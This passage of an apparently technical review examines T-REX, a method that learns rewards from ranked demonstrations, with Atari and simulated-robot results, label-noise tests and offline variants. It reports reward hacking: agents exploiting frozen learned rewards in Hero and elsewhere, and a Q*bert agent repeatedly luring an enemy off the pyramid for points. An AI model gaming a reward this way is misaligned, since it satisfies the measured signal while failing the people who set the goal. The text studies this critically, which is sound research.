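Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained similar networks to predict the true reward of each frame directly, without masking the score. In Seaquest, the predictions depended most consistently on the score display, because its digits change in the same frame in which the reward arrives. The network could use that change without reading the number. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the predictions depended mostly on the ball. A visible score would probably be a bigger problem in T-REX, because the better snippet in nearly every pair would show a higher score.

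Michaud and colleagues then removed the score display and trained new agents on the reward network already learned for Seaquest. The network's predictions became much noisier, and the agents' average score was 540, compared with 712 with the display. But agents trained on the true reward also scored lower without the display, falling from 1,746 to 934, so the learned-reward agents' drop can't be attributed to the reward network alone.

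The masks add little human knowledge, since none of them indicates which behavior is good. Covering the score mostly makes the test fairer, because real tasks rarely come with a running score. Some of the other masks make learning harder. Christiano and colleagues told their human judges that running out of air in Seaquest was very bad, but with the oxygen meter masked, the network's input doesn't show when air is running low.

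Still, a person has to know a game well to decide which displays are shortcuts, and people choose differently which ones to mask. Christiano and colleagues blanked out Enduro's speedometer, while the T-REX mask left the upper half of the dashboard visible. In video of a household robot, a time stamp or the changing light from a window might be a shortcut like the score in a game, and nobody may think to cover it.

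### Predicting the score of better games

A learned reward could rank 12 mediocre games correctly and still be useless for judging good ones. To test for this, Brown and colleagues plotted predicted return against true return for games outside the training set, some of them far better than any demonstration. They rescaled the predictions to the range of the true returns because the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary.

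The predictions extrapolated accurately in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The match was weaker in Pong, Hero and Q\*bert. Among the robots, the correlation was strong for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and weaker for the four-legged Ant. The masks may partly explain the poor result in Pong. With the score covered, a rally looks the same whether the player is ahead or far behind, so the screen shows no lasting sign of progress, unlike in Breakout, where holes remain in the wall.

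These plots are good evidence that the reward captures more than the 12 demonstrations, but they make it look better than it is in games where better players last longer. In Breakout, even a reward of 1 for every frame would produce a fairly good plot. The robot demonstrations all last 1,000 steps, which largely removes this problem for the robot tasks.

The choice of test episodes matters too. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues took them from agents that had trained for longer on the true reward. Such agents play for points, so the plots provide little evidence about the odd behavior that an agent might discover while optimizing the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues compared true and learned rewards in a similar way. The two agreed well in Hero over stretches of 1,000 steps, but Hero was also one of the games in which new agents learned to exploit a frozen reward.

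An agent can also do well when the plot is poor. The Q\*bert reward extrapolated badly, but the agent trained on it far outscored the demonstrations because it learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid.

### Covering the screen patch by patch

Brown and colleagues also looked for the parts of the screen that influence the reward. They covered a patch of 3×3 pixels in one of the four frames with the game's background color, recorded how much the predicted reward changed, then moved the patch by one pixel and repeated the measurement. A full pass over one observation requires almost 27,000 measurements. They scored each pixel's importance by adding up the absolute changes from all the patches that covered it, and plotted the scores as a heat map, called an *attention map*.

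The technique is adapted from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), which blurs a small region instead of covering it. A blur makes an object's exact position uncertain, whereas a patch in the background color can erase a small object like the ball.

They made these maps for the observations with the highest and lowest predicted reward among the games in the extrapolation plots. The observations are informative in themselves:

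| Game | Highest predicted reward | Lowest predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | The player destroys an enemy ship | An enemy shot destroys the player's ship |
| Breakout | Many bricks are gone and the ball is about to hit another | No bricks are gone |
| Enduro | The player's car passes another car | The player's car falls behind |
| Hero | Hard to interpret | A bomb kills the player's character instead of destroying a wall |
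| Q\*bert | The player has reached the second level | Hard to interpret |
| Seaquest | The submarine is in a fairly safe area | An enemy is about to hit the submarine |
| Space Invaders | All the aliens are gone and the barriers are intact | The game has just started and all the aliens are alive |

The Space Invaders result is the most striking because no demonstration had cleared the screen. The network had presumably learned that fewer aliens are better and extended that trend to zero aliens. In Seaquest, the lowest reward comes just before an enemy hits the submarine. This gives the agent an early warning that the true score doesn't provide, since the score doesn't fall even when the submarine is hit.

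The maps were mostly plausible as well. The reward depended mainly on the remaining bricks in Breakout, the ball in Pong and nearby enemies in Seaquest. In Enduro, it also depended partly on the odometer, which rises with the distance driven and had been left visible by the mask. The D-REX reward depended somewhat on the speedometer in Enduro, and in Pong it also depended on artifacts outside the playing field. The Q\*bert maps highlight the stairs, but Brown and colleagues could not interpret these maps in either paper.

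Brown and colleagues conclude that the networks learned relevant features, but the maps only partly support this. They show the absolute size of each change, so the Breakout map shows that the bricks matter but not whether the reward rises or falls when one disappears. The maps also cannot show the effect of something missing, because painting empty background in the background color changes nothing. On the cleared Space Invaders screen, the map highlights the barriers, even though the absence of aliens may be the main reason for the high reward.

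### Checking an explanation by changing the game

A heat map can suggest a wrong explanation of what a network has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on such maps, and only 3 had further experimental support. One Breakout map highlighted a gap in the wall, which seemed to confirm that the agent aims the ball at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the gap sideways, the highlighted pattern did not move with it. In maps of Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score appeared about as important as the player's figure. When they altered the score display in four different ways, the agent's play got worse by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed.

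Michaud and colleagues applied the same kind of test to a learned reward instead of a policy, in a small grid where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. Their map suggested that the network used only the picture after the agent's move and ignored where the goal had been before it. They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not, since the agent covers the block when it arrives. To check, they edited the pictures by hand. When they erased the goal, the network predicted a reward close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, it predicted about 0 for an agent standing on the first.

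An equivalent test of the Space Invaders reward would be to add aliens back to the cleared screen one at a time and check whether the predicted reward falls with each. Editing images takes more work than making heat maps, but it can refute a specific explanation.

Later research has extended this approach and tried to avoid the need for it. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) compares the reward for a stretch of behavior with the reward for an altered version, a method that works for any type of reward function. It notes that learning the reward as a human-readable decision tree instead may hurt performance. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward as a computer program and refines the program until it fits expert demonstrations. A person can then read the program and test it like any other code.

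For rewards that score text, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks the network's internal activity into features with individual weights. The sign of each weight shows whether the feature raises or lowers the reward, which the T-REX maps don't show. For example, a feature that responds to text offering guidance and support has a positive weight. Researchers still blur parts of the screen to analyze game-playing agents, as in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

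Even someone who fully understands a reward may not be able to predict how an agent will behave. Different rewards can lead to the same policy, as *IR³* (2026) acknowledges when it tries to reconstruct the rewards behind trained language models. For example, Michaud and colleagues trained agents on the shortcut reward from the grid, using a new grid with goals in both corners, where the reward's predictions were wrong almost everywhere. It gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. That small difference was enough for the agents to do about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

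But Michaud and colleagues also describe a grid in which the same reward would fail completely. This grid contains an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. With no goal blocks left, the network would predict a reward of 1 at every step, so the agent would head for that object and never earn a point.

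## Training a policy on the learned reward

After training the reward network on the ranking, T-REX freezes the network's weights. A new agent starts from random play, and at every step the network assigns a reward to the state the agent reaches. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards as it would use rewards from the game. Brown and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) with the default settings of a public implementation. On Atari, each agent trained for 50 million frames, equivalent to more than nine days of play at 60 frames per second.

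### How PPO improves a policy

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop with two steps. First, several copies of the current policy play for a short stretch (eight copies for 128 steps each in the Atari experiments). Then the algorithm uses the data from this play to update the policy, discards the data and starts again.

The adjustment depends on each action's *advantage*, which measures how much better things went after the action than the algorithm expected. A second network estimates $V(s)$, the discounted return that the policy will probably collect from state $s$ onward. If the stretch ends at step $T$, a simple estimate of the advantage is

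$$\hat A_t=\hat r_\theta(s_t)+\gamma\,\hat r_\theta(s_{t+1})+\dots+\gamma^{T-t}V(s_T)-V(s_t).$$

PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. But the data come from the old policy, so they are a poor guide to a very different one. PPO therefore limits how much it can gain from any single change. Let $k_t$ be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

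$$\min\big(k_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(k_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a number outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and the old policy moved the paddle left with a probability of 0.20. If the move turned out well, raising its probability to 0.24 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no extra benefit. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, PPO averaged 0.82. Without any limit, it averaged −0.39, which is worse than random play.

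PPO, trained on the true score, also produced the Atari demonstrations, so its results with the true score are a useful reference point. If PPO plays a game well when trained on the true score but badly when trained on the learned reward, the learned reward is probably at fault.

### Rescaling the reward

The ranking doesn't determine the scale of the learned reward, but reinforcement learning is sensitive to scale. Ibarz and colleagues shifted and scaled their rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by trial and error. For Atari, Brown and colleagues instead passed each reward through the sigmoid function, the same $\sigma$ that turns a difference in returns into a probability, so every reward was between 0 and 1.

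The sigmoid preserves the order of individual states but can reverse the order of trajectories. Suppose one trajectory earns learned rewards of 2 and 2, and another earns 0 and 5. The second has the higher total, 5 against 4. After the sigmoid, the totals are about 1.76 for the first and 1.49 for the second, so the first ranks higher. PPO therefore maximizes a somewhat different function from the one that T-REX fitted to the ranking. The sigmoid also flattens high rewards. An increase from 5 to 8 adds less than 0.007 after the sigmoid. This keeps a single implausibly high output from dominating the training, but it also weakens the incentive to improve further when states already have high learned rewards.

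Since the sigmoid makes every reward positive, the agent has an incentive to keep playing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a typical reward of 0.5 per step, the rest of a long game is worth about $0.5/(1-0.99)=50$. Losing the last life forfeits all of this, while a single step can earn at most 1. Some of the Atari scores may therefore reflect the incentive to survive. However, for D-REX, which uses the same sigmoid, Brown and colleagues found that a constant reward of 1 per step did better than the learned reward only on Pong.

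The simulated robots received a different reward. Brown and colleagues divided the output of each of the five reward networks by its standard deviation, so that no network would dominate, and averaged the results. They then subtracted the simulator's own control penalty, which grows with the force the robot applies at its joints:

$$R(s,a)=\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\hat r_k(s)}{\mathrm{sd}_k}-c\,\lVert a\rVert^2 .$$

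Averaging helps because the five networks learn from different random pairs of snippets. If one network badly overrates an unfamiliar state and the other four don't, the average contains only a fifth of the error.

The penalty is a small hand-written term that discourages violent movements. A reward that depends only on the state can't express the penalty directly, because it doesn't take the action as input. Christiano and colleagues removed the same penalty from their experiments because a person watching a video can't see the forces. By keeping it, Brown and colleagues gave their robots part of the true reward. They checked that the penalty alone does not produce forward movement, as expected, since a robot can avoid it entirely by applying no force.

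### The Atari scores

The table shows true game scores. The last column comes from Schulman and colleagues, who trained PPO on the true score for 40 million frames. They did not report a result for Hero.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 | 1,590.0 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 | 274.8 |
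| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.28 | 758.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 | 20.7 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 | 14,293.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 | 1,204.5 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 | 942.5 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero, and in four games it more than doubled that score. In Breakout and Enduro, it scored roughly seven times as high as the best demonstration and about four fifths as high as PPO trained on the true score. The result was weaker in Pong, where the agent lost by less than the demonstrator but still lost on average, whereas PPO trained on the true score won almost every point.

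In Beam Rider, Q\*bert and Space Invaders, T-REX scored higher than PPO trained on the true score. The Q\*bert result comes from a trick that the demonstrator never used. In the other two games, the learned reward may have been easier to learn from. Christiano and colleagues observed something similar with their robots, which did slightly better with a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons than with the true reward. They suggest that a learned reward can give the agent credit for behavior that usually leads to success, before it succeeds.

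These comparisons are rough, however, because Brown and colleagues report the best of three training runs, while Schulman and colleagues averaged their three. For each game, Brown and colleagues trained three agents with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and other random choices. Each agent then played the game 30 times, and the table gives the highest of the three average scores. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

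Choosing the best seed is unlikely to account for a sevenfold improvement over the demonstrations, but it could matter in Seaquest and Pong, where the margins are small. It may also inflate the Breakout score considerably, because Ibarz and colleagues found that Breakout results vary a great deal depending on whether the agent discovers how to send the ball behind the wall. However, the comparison favors the demonstrator in one respect, because the demonstrator's score is its best of 12 games, while the T-REX score is an average of 30.

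Brown and colleagues could identify the best seed because they knew the true score. But someone using T-REX on a task without a score would have to watch all three agents and judge them, or accept the result of a single run.

### Learning from novice humans

Demonstrations from a partly trained PPO agent may suit T-REX unusually well, because the ranked games show a single learner improving step by step. Brown and colleagues therefore also tried games played by novice humans, from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset. For each of five titles, they removed games with duplicate scores, sorted the rest by score and selected 12. The T-REX column again shows the best of three seeds.

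| Game | Best human game | Average human game | T-REX | PPO on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0 | 42.0 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 | 2,096.5 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 | 14,293.3 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 | 942.5 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 | 37,389.0 |

T-REX scored between two and eight times as much as the best human demonstration in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, so it doesn't depend on demonstrations from another PPO agent. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and scored less than the average novice in Ms Pacman.

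Brown and colleagues point out that Montezuma's Revenge, Ms Pacman and Hero all involve navigating a maze while pursuing several goals, such as blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies in Hero. But PPO's scores suggest that the three failures don't all have the same cause. PPO earned only 42 points in Montezuma's Revenge even when trained on the true score, because random play hardly ever reaches anything that earns points. So the T-REX agent might have scored 0 there even with a very good reward.

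In Ms Pacman, PPO trained on the true score did better than the best novice. PPO can also learn Hero, since a PPO agent that was still training produced the 13,235-point demonstration. The learned reward is therefore more likely than PPO to explain the poor results in these two games.

A reward is harder to infer from a ranking when the game has several goals. Ibarz and colleagues note that a comparison between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as one between 10 and 100. To learn how much a rescue is worth relative to a destroyed enemy, the network needs pairs in which one outweighs the other, and 12 games may contain few such pairs. In Seaquest, Ibarz and colleagues found that even thousands of labels did not convey how much more valuable it is to surface with all the divers than to shoot enemies. Breakout and Space Invaders are easier because almost all progress shows up as fewer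 bricks or fewer aliens.

### Robots that crawl faster

For the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the true reward for 64,000 simulation steps and saved 100 versions of it during training. Each version produced one demonstration of 1,000 steps. T-REX learned from only the worst of these, grouped into stages of increasing quality. For HalfCheetah, stage 1 contains the worst 9 demonstrations, stage 2 the worst 12 and stage 3 the worst 24.

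The table shows the distance traveled. The T-REX figures are averages over five training runs with five trials each, so they are more reliable than the Atari scores.

| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 7.71 | 7.39 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 23.59 | 8.42 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 57.13 | 26.28 | 199.11 |
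| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 3.52 | 8.09 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 4.41 | 10.99 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 4.58 | 12.63 | 15.94 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 26.56 | 5.84 | 182.23 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. In Hopper, it came close to the result of PPO trained on the true reward, using only the nine worst demonstrations. The slightly better set in stage 2 led to a worse result, so adding better demonstrations doesn't always help.

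In the HalfCheetah videos, the robot crawls in the early demonstrations, and the T-REX agent trained on them crawls faster. With the stage 2 demonstrations, the agent adopts the gait of the best one and makes it faster and somewhat steadier. It learns a nearly optimal gait only in stage 3. The learned reward evidently captures more than "move forward", since a reward for speed alone would not favor crawling. Part of it seems to reflect how the better demonstrations looked. Crawling may also have been the easiest gait for training to find, although PPO on the true reward traveled more than four times as far.

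In stage 2 of Ant, the best demonstration covered 54.64 units, T-REX covered 7.34, and BCO, which only copies the demonstrations, covered 26.56. PPO reached 182.23 with the true reward, so the failure must lie in the learned reward. Brown and colleagues attribute it to the weaker correlation between predicted and true returns in this task. But they plotted that correlation for the stage 1 demonstrations, from which T-REX learned to outperform the demonstrator. A weak correlation is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't explain why T-REX succeeded in stage 1 and failed in stage 2.

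### Sixty-six comparisons against thousands

Ibarz and colleagues used far more human input than T-REX, and the gap in labels is larger than Brown and colleagues report. Brown and colleagues compare the 66 pairs in a ranking of 12 games with 3,400 labels, but the Ibarz scores they quote come from runs that used the full 6,800 labels, plus 1,000 that a program generated from the demonstrations. The agents in those runs also trained for four times as many frames as T-REX's agents.

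Counting labels exaggerates the difference in human effort. Each of the 6,800 labels compares two 1.7-second clips, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person can provide 750 labels an hour, so the full set would take about nine hours. Ranking 12 games means watching 12 whole games, perhaps several times. If each game lasts five minutes and is watched once, this takes an hour, or about a ninth of the time.

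The scores are hard to compare because the demonstrations differ so much. In Q\*bert, the best demonstration that Ibarz and colleagues used scored 99,450 points, and their agent reached 14,000. The best demonstration given to T-REX scored 800, and its agent reached 32,345.8. In Enduro, their best demonstration scored 803 and their agent 1,200, compared with 84 and 586.8 for T-REX. T-REX improved more on its demonstrator in both games, but its final score was higher only in Q\*bert.

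Demonstrations do not always help the method of Ibarz and colleagues either. Its training includes a term that favors the demonstrator's action over the alternatives by a fixed margin, which limits the agent when the demonstrator plays badly. In Enduro, their agents scored 1,600 when they learned from comparisons alone and 1,200 with demonstrations. Neither paper includes a fair test of the two methods, which would give both the same recordings and the same amount of a person's time.

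### When the agent leaves the recordings behind

An agent that outperforms every demonstration must reach states that no demonstration contains. The reward network still assigns rewards to these states, but nobody has checked those rewards against a ranking.

Reinforcement learning makes the reward network's errors more harmful because it searches for high predicted rewards, and some of them are high only by mistake. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 equally good strategies, and the network's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. The strategy with the highest predicted return will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations. A reward network can therefore be accurate for typical behavior and still badly wrong about the behavior that PPO settles on.

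With a frozen reward, nothing corrects such a mistake. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, new labels could correct these errors during training, and policies kept exploiting the reward only when it was frozen, in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The frozen version did not do significantly better in any of their nine games, although a finished reward might seem easier to train on than one that keeps changing. Their Hero reward drew on expert demonstrations and thousands of labels and was still exploited, so T-REX's score of 0 in that game can't be due only to the poor quality of its 12 demonstrations.

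Errors in the learned reward on states outside the demonstrations harm the policy much more in some games than in others. In Breakout and Enduro, T-REX agents trained for 50 million frames on a fixed learned reward and scored far higher than any of the demonstrations. What the reward network had learned about bricks and passing cars still applied in the new states.

A newer approach keeps updating the reward without further human judgments. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a network on recordings of several demonstrators of unknown skill to estimate how likely each action is to come from an optimal policy, and use that estimate as the reward. As the agent trains, they add its behavior to the network's training data as examples of suboptimal behavior, so the network can't keep giving high rewards to a strange new strategy.

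This updating mattered most when the data were poor. In one test, only about a tenth of the recorded actions came from a fully trained policy. Between 43% and 79% of the actions that the network initially classified as optimal really were optimal, depending on the robot. After the updates, 88% to 99.9% were.

Treating everything the agent does as suboptimal also penalizes genuine improvements. Pan and colleagues recognize that the network's predictions become unreliable as the agent gets better, and they stop relabeling the recordings once the labels settle. Their experiments don't show whether the method can surpass its best demonstrator, because even the worst datasets contained some optimal actions. T-REX has the opposite risk. It leaves the agent free to discover better behavior, but the agent may instead find behavior that the network wrongly scores as better.

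### Training without leaving the data

Another way to limit the problem is *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains the policy entirely on recordings, so the agent never acts in the environment during training. It is useful when practice is expensive or dangerous, or when a company already owns a large collection of recordings.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, 2023) describes a system that learns a reward from comparisons of recorded behavior and then trains a policy offline. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) do the same with a T-REX reward in *TROFI*. Most of them work at the game company Electronic Arts, which has many recordings of players but no written reward for enjoyable, humanlike play.

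TROFI starts with a fixed dataset of states, actions and next states. A judge ranks some of the trajectories, and T-REX fits a reward network to the ranking. The network assigns a reward to every state in the dataset, including those in unranked trajectories. The TD3+BC algorithm then trains a policy on the labeled data.

TD3+BC learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average, over the dataset $D$, of

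$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{2.5}{\text{average of }|Q|}.$$

The first term favors actions with a high estimated return, and the second penalizes deviation from the recorded action $a$. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ keeps the two terms in balance. If every learned reward were ten times as large, $Q$ would grow tenfold and $\lambda$ would shrink to a tenth, leaving their product unchanged.

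In this design, the reward network scores only recorded states, so the agent can't expose it to unfamiliar states during training. However, $Q$ can still overrate actions that aren't in the dataset. The second term reduces this risk but also limits how far the policy can improve on the recorded behavior.

Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d) with data from D4RL, a public collection for offline reinforcement learning. D4RL scores are scaled so that 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert performance. They also used a 3D city game in which a character has to ride an elevator, cross a bridge and shoot through a wall to reach a goal. They ranked the trajectories by true reward instead of using a human judge.

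The table averages the scores for the three robots. The "constant reward" column shows TD3+BC's scores when every state earns the same reward, so the reward contains no information about the task.

| Dataset | Behavioral cloning | Constant reward | True reward | TROFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (a partly trained policy) | 26.0 | 37.8 | 63.8 | 70.7 |
| Medium-replay (its earlier training data) | 20.9 | 27.5 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
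| Medium-expert (a mixture) | 56.4 | 40.2 | 99.2 | 101.1 |
| Expert | 90.9 | 40.0 | 105.6 | 105.9 |
| 3D city game | 33.8 | 33.1 | 34.4 | 34.5 |

On the robot tasks, TROFI did about as well as the same algorithm with the true reward and far better than cloning. It also beat ORIL, a rival method that requires expert demonstrations, on 9 of the 12 robot datasets. The city game is much weaker evidence, because a constant reward scored 33.1 there, only 1.4 points below TROFI. Sestini and colleagues conclude from the game that a ranking can replace a complex hand-made reward, but a dataset on which a meaningless reward does this well is of little use for telling good rewards from bad ones. Shin found that some existing offline benchmarks work well for testing reward learning and proposed others with more open-ended behavior.

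TROFI's apparent lead over the true reward disappears when the same share of trajectories is ranked in every dataset. Sestini and colleagues tried ranking 100%, 50%, 10% and 5% of the trajectories, and their main results use whichever share worked best on each dataset. With one share for all 12 robot datasets, TROFI averages between 80.0 and 82.3, which roughly matches the 82.7 for the true reward. The、small differences between the shares are encouraging, because 5% of a Hopper dataset can be as few as 10 trajectories. Errors in the ranking also did little harm on one HalfCheetah dataset, where moving a fifth of the ranked trajectories to random positions lowered the score only from 92.5 to 90.0.

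On a few datasets, TROFI beat training on the true reward by a wide margin, for example by 80.3 to 59.3 on the medium Hopper data. Sestini and colleagues suggest that the learned reward makes $Q$ easier to estimate. On the medium HalfCheetah data, the correlation between $Q$ and the actual discounted returns was 0.56 under the learned reward but only 0.14 under the true one. When they rescaled the true reward to resemble the learned one, the policy trained on it improved. The learned reward's advantage therefore came from numerical values that made $Q$ easier to estimate, rather than from any information about the goal that the true reward lacked.

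TROFI failed on Adroit, a set of tasks in which a robotic hand opens doors, swings a hammer and manipulates other objects. Its scores on 12 datasets total 128.4, compared with 706.6 for behavioral cloning. But TD3+BC scored only 124.0 with the true reward, so a better reward would not have helped. When Sestini and colleagues kept the learned reward but replaced TD3+BC with implicit Q-learning, another offline algorithm, the total rose to 588.3.

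## Rankings from human judges and from the order of learning

In almost every experiment described so far, a program ranked the demonstrations by their true returns, so the reward network was trained on a perfect ranking even though it never received the scores. When a task has no score, a person has to rank the demonstrations and will make mistakes. Brown and colleagues therefore deliberately added errors to a correct ranking and also paid strangers to compare games. In a third experiment, they used no judges and ranked the attempts by when they were made.

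### Swapping neighbors in the list

To test artificial errors, the researchers used the weakest set of Hopper demonstrations. They sorted the nine recordings by true return, swapped randomly chosen neighbors in the list, and counted how many of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs (five or six) were in the wrong order, and then got gradually worse. The results are averages over nine runs at each noise level.

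Swapping neighbors is a mild kind of error because it mostly confuses attempts of similar quality. The worst attempt can rank above the best only if at least eight of the 36 pairs (22%) are wrong. These are the pair made up of the best and worst attempts, and at least one pair for each of the seven attempts between them. With 15% of pairs wrong, the best attempt therefore always ranks above the worst in the list the network learns from. A judge who misunderstands the task could do more damage with the same number of errors.

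Random labeling errors shrink the differences in a learned reward, but reverse them only if more than 50% of the labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels comparing two kinds of snippet are wrong, the T-REX loss is lowest when their total rewards differ by about 2.2. If 37% are wrong, the best difference is 0.53. But this requires enough labels for the errors to average out. Twelve games provide at most 66, and cutting the games into snippets copies the wrong labels along with the right ones.

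### Six votes for each pair of games

Brown and colleagues collected the human judgments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two of the 12 Atari demonstrations side by side and chose the better one or "Not Sure". Each pair received six answers, and the most common became its label. Brown and colleagues dropped pairs if the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won, leaving 54 to 59 labels per game. Six answers for each of 66 pairs make 396 judgments per game, so the figure of 66 comparisons understates the human effort needed when single judges are unreliable.

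The table compares the resulting scores with those from the true ranking. The last column comes from the D-REX paper, in which Brown and colleagues trained agents on a constant reward of 1 per step. They did not test Hero.

| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, human labels | T-REX, true ranking | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% of 54 | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 | 5,583.5 |
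| Breakout | 88.1% of 59 | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 58.6% of 58 | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 | 0 |
| Hero | 77.6% of 58 | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 | – |
| Pong | 79.6% of 54 | −6 | −13.0 | −2.0 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% of 58 | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% of 56 | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% of 59 | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 | 624 |

With human labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The paper's main text gives the labels' accuracy as 63% to 88%, but the appendix lists Enduro at 58.6%. This omission matters because T-REX's good result on Enduro became a complete failure with human labels.

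Breakout and Space Invaders are the best evidence that T-REX can work with human judges. In both games, the agents scored about as high as they did with the true ranking and far higher than with a constant reward. These games also had the most accurate labels (12% and 15% wrong), so their results are consistent with the Hopper test but don't extend it much. In Seaquest, the agent still learned to play with about 20% of the labels wrong, but it beat the best demonstration by only 55 points, and the scores are again the best of three training runs. The Q\*bert score probably depends more on how well the agent exploited the trick with the enemy than on the labels.

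Brown and colleagues consider these accuracies a lower bound, because the workers had not played the games themselves and some may have clicked at random. People ranking their own attempts would presumably do better. But human labels can also be much worse. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two datasets of a robotic hand manipulating a pen, 60% and 55% of human comparisons contradicted the true reward, more than the 50% expected from random labels. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), human labelers typically disagree about 25% of the time.

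### Why bad labels ruined Enduro but not Beam Rider

The labels for Beam Rider were hardly more accurate than those for Enduro. The percentages work out to 34 correct labels in each game, with 20 wrong ones in Beam Rider and 24 in Enduro. Random guessing would get at least 34 of the 58 Enduro pairs right about 12% of the time.

Much of the difference probably comes from the games. In Beam Rider, an agent that only tries to stay alive scores very well. An agent trained with a constant reward earned 5,583.5 points, more than T-REX earned with either ranking. Since the sigmoid makes every Atari reward positive, even a poor reward network encourages survival, so the Beam Rider score is weak evidence of the labels' quality. In Enduro, the agent can make the game last indefinitely by doing nothing, so a reward for survival leads to a score of 0. The network has to learn from the labels that driving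 is better than standing still.

The training examples may also have contributed. In Beam Rider, the snippet from the higher-ranked game never started earlier than the other snippet, so even a mislabeled example favored a later stage of play, which often means more progress. The Enduro examples compared whole games, so wrong labels were not offset in this way. Brown and colleagues did not test either explanation.

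Which pairs the judges get wrong also matters, but the paper gives only the number of errors. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) had a small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compare pictures from CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The agent learned to balance the pole even though 45.8% of the model's labels were wrong. Most errors were between nearly identical pictures, where the correct answer makes little difference to the reward. When they spread the same share of errors evenly over all pairs, the agent failed.

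Labeling errors can do more harm when they aren't random. Li and colleagues also trained simulated robots with an algorithm designed to filter out wrong labels. With 40% of the labels wrong at random, the return on HalfCheetah was 309. It was 2 when the same share of errors fell on the pairs that the current reward network was least able to tell apart. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a set of human labels is good enough.

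One remedy is to add information that doesn't come from the judges. *TREND* (2025) reports error rates of up to 40% in labels from vision-language models, and combines the labels with a few expert demonstrations. This loses one advantage of T-REX, which is that it needs no expert.

### Sorting attempts by date

People who practice usually improve, so the order of their attempts roughly indicates quality without anyone having to rank them. Brown and colleagues tested this with the same robot demonstrations as before, recorded while a PPO agent was learning. They assumed that each attempt was better than all the earlier ones, instead of sorting the attempts by true return. The table shows the distance traveled.

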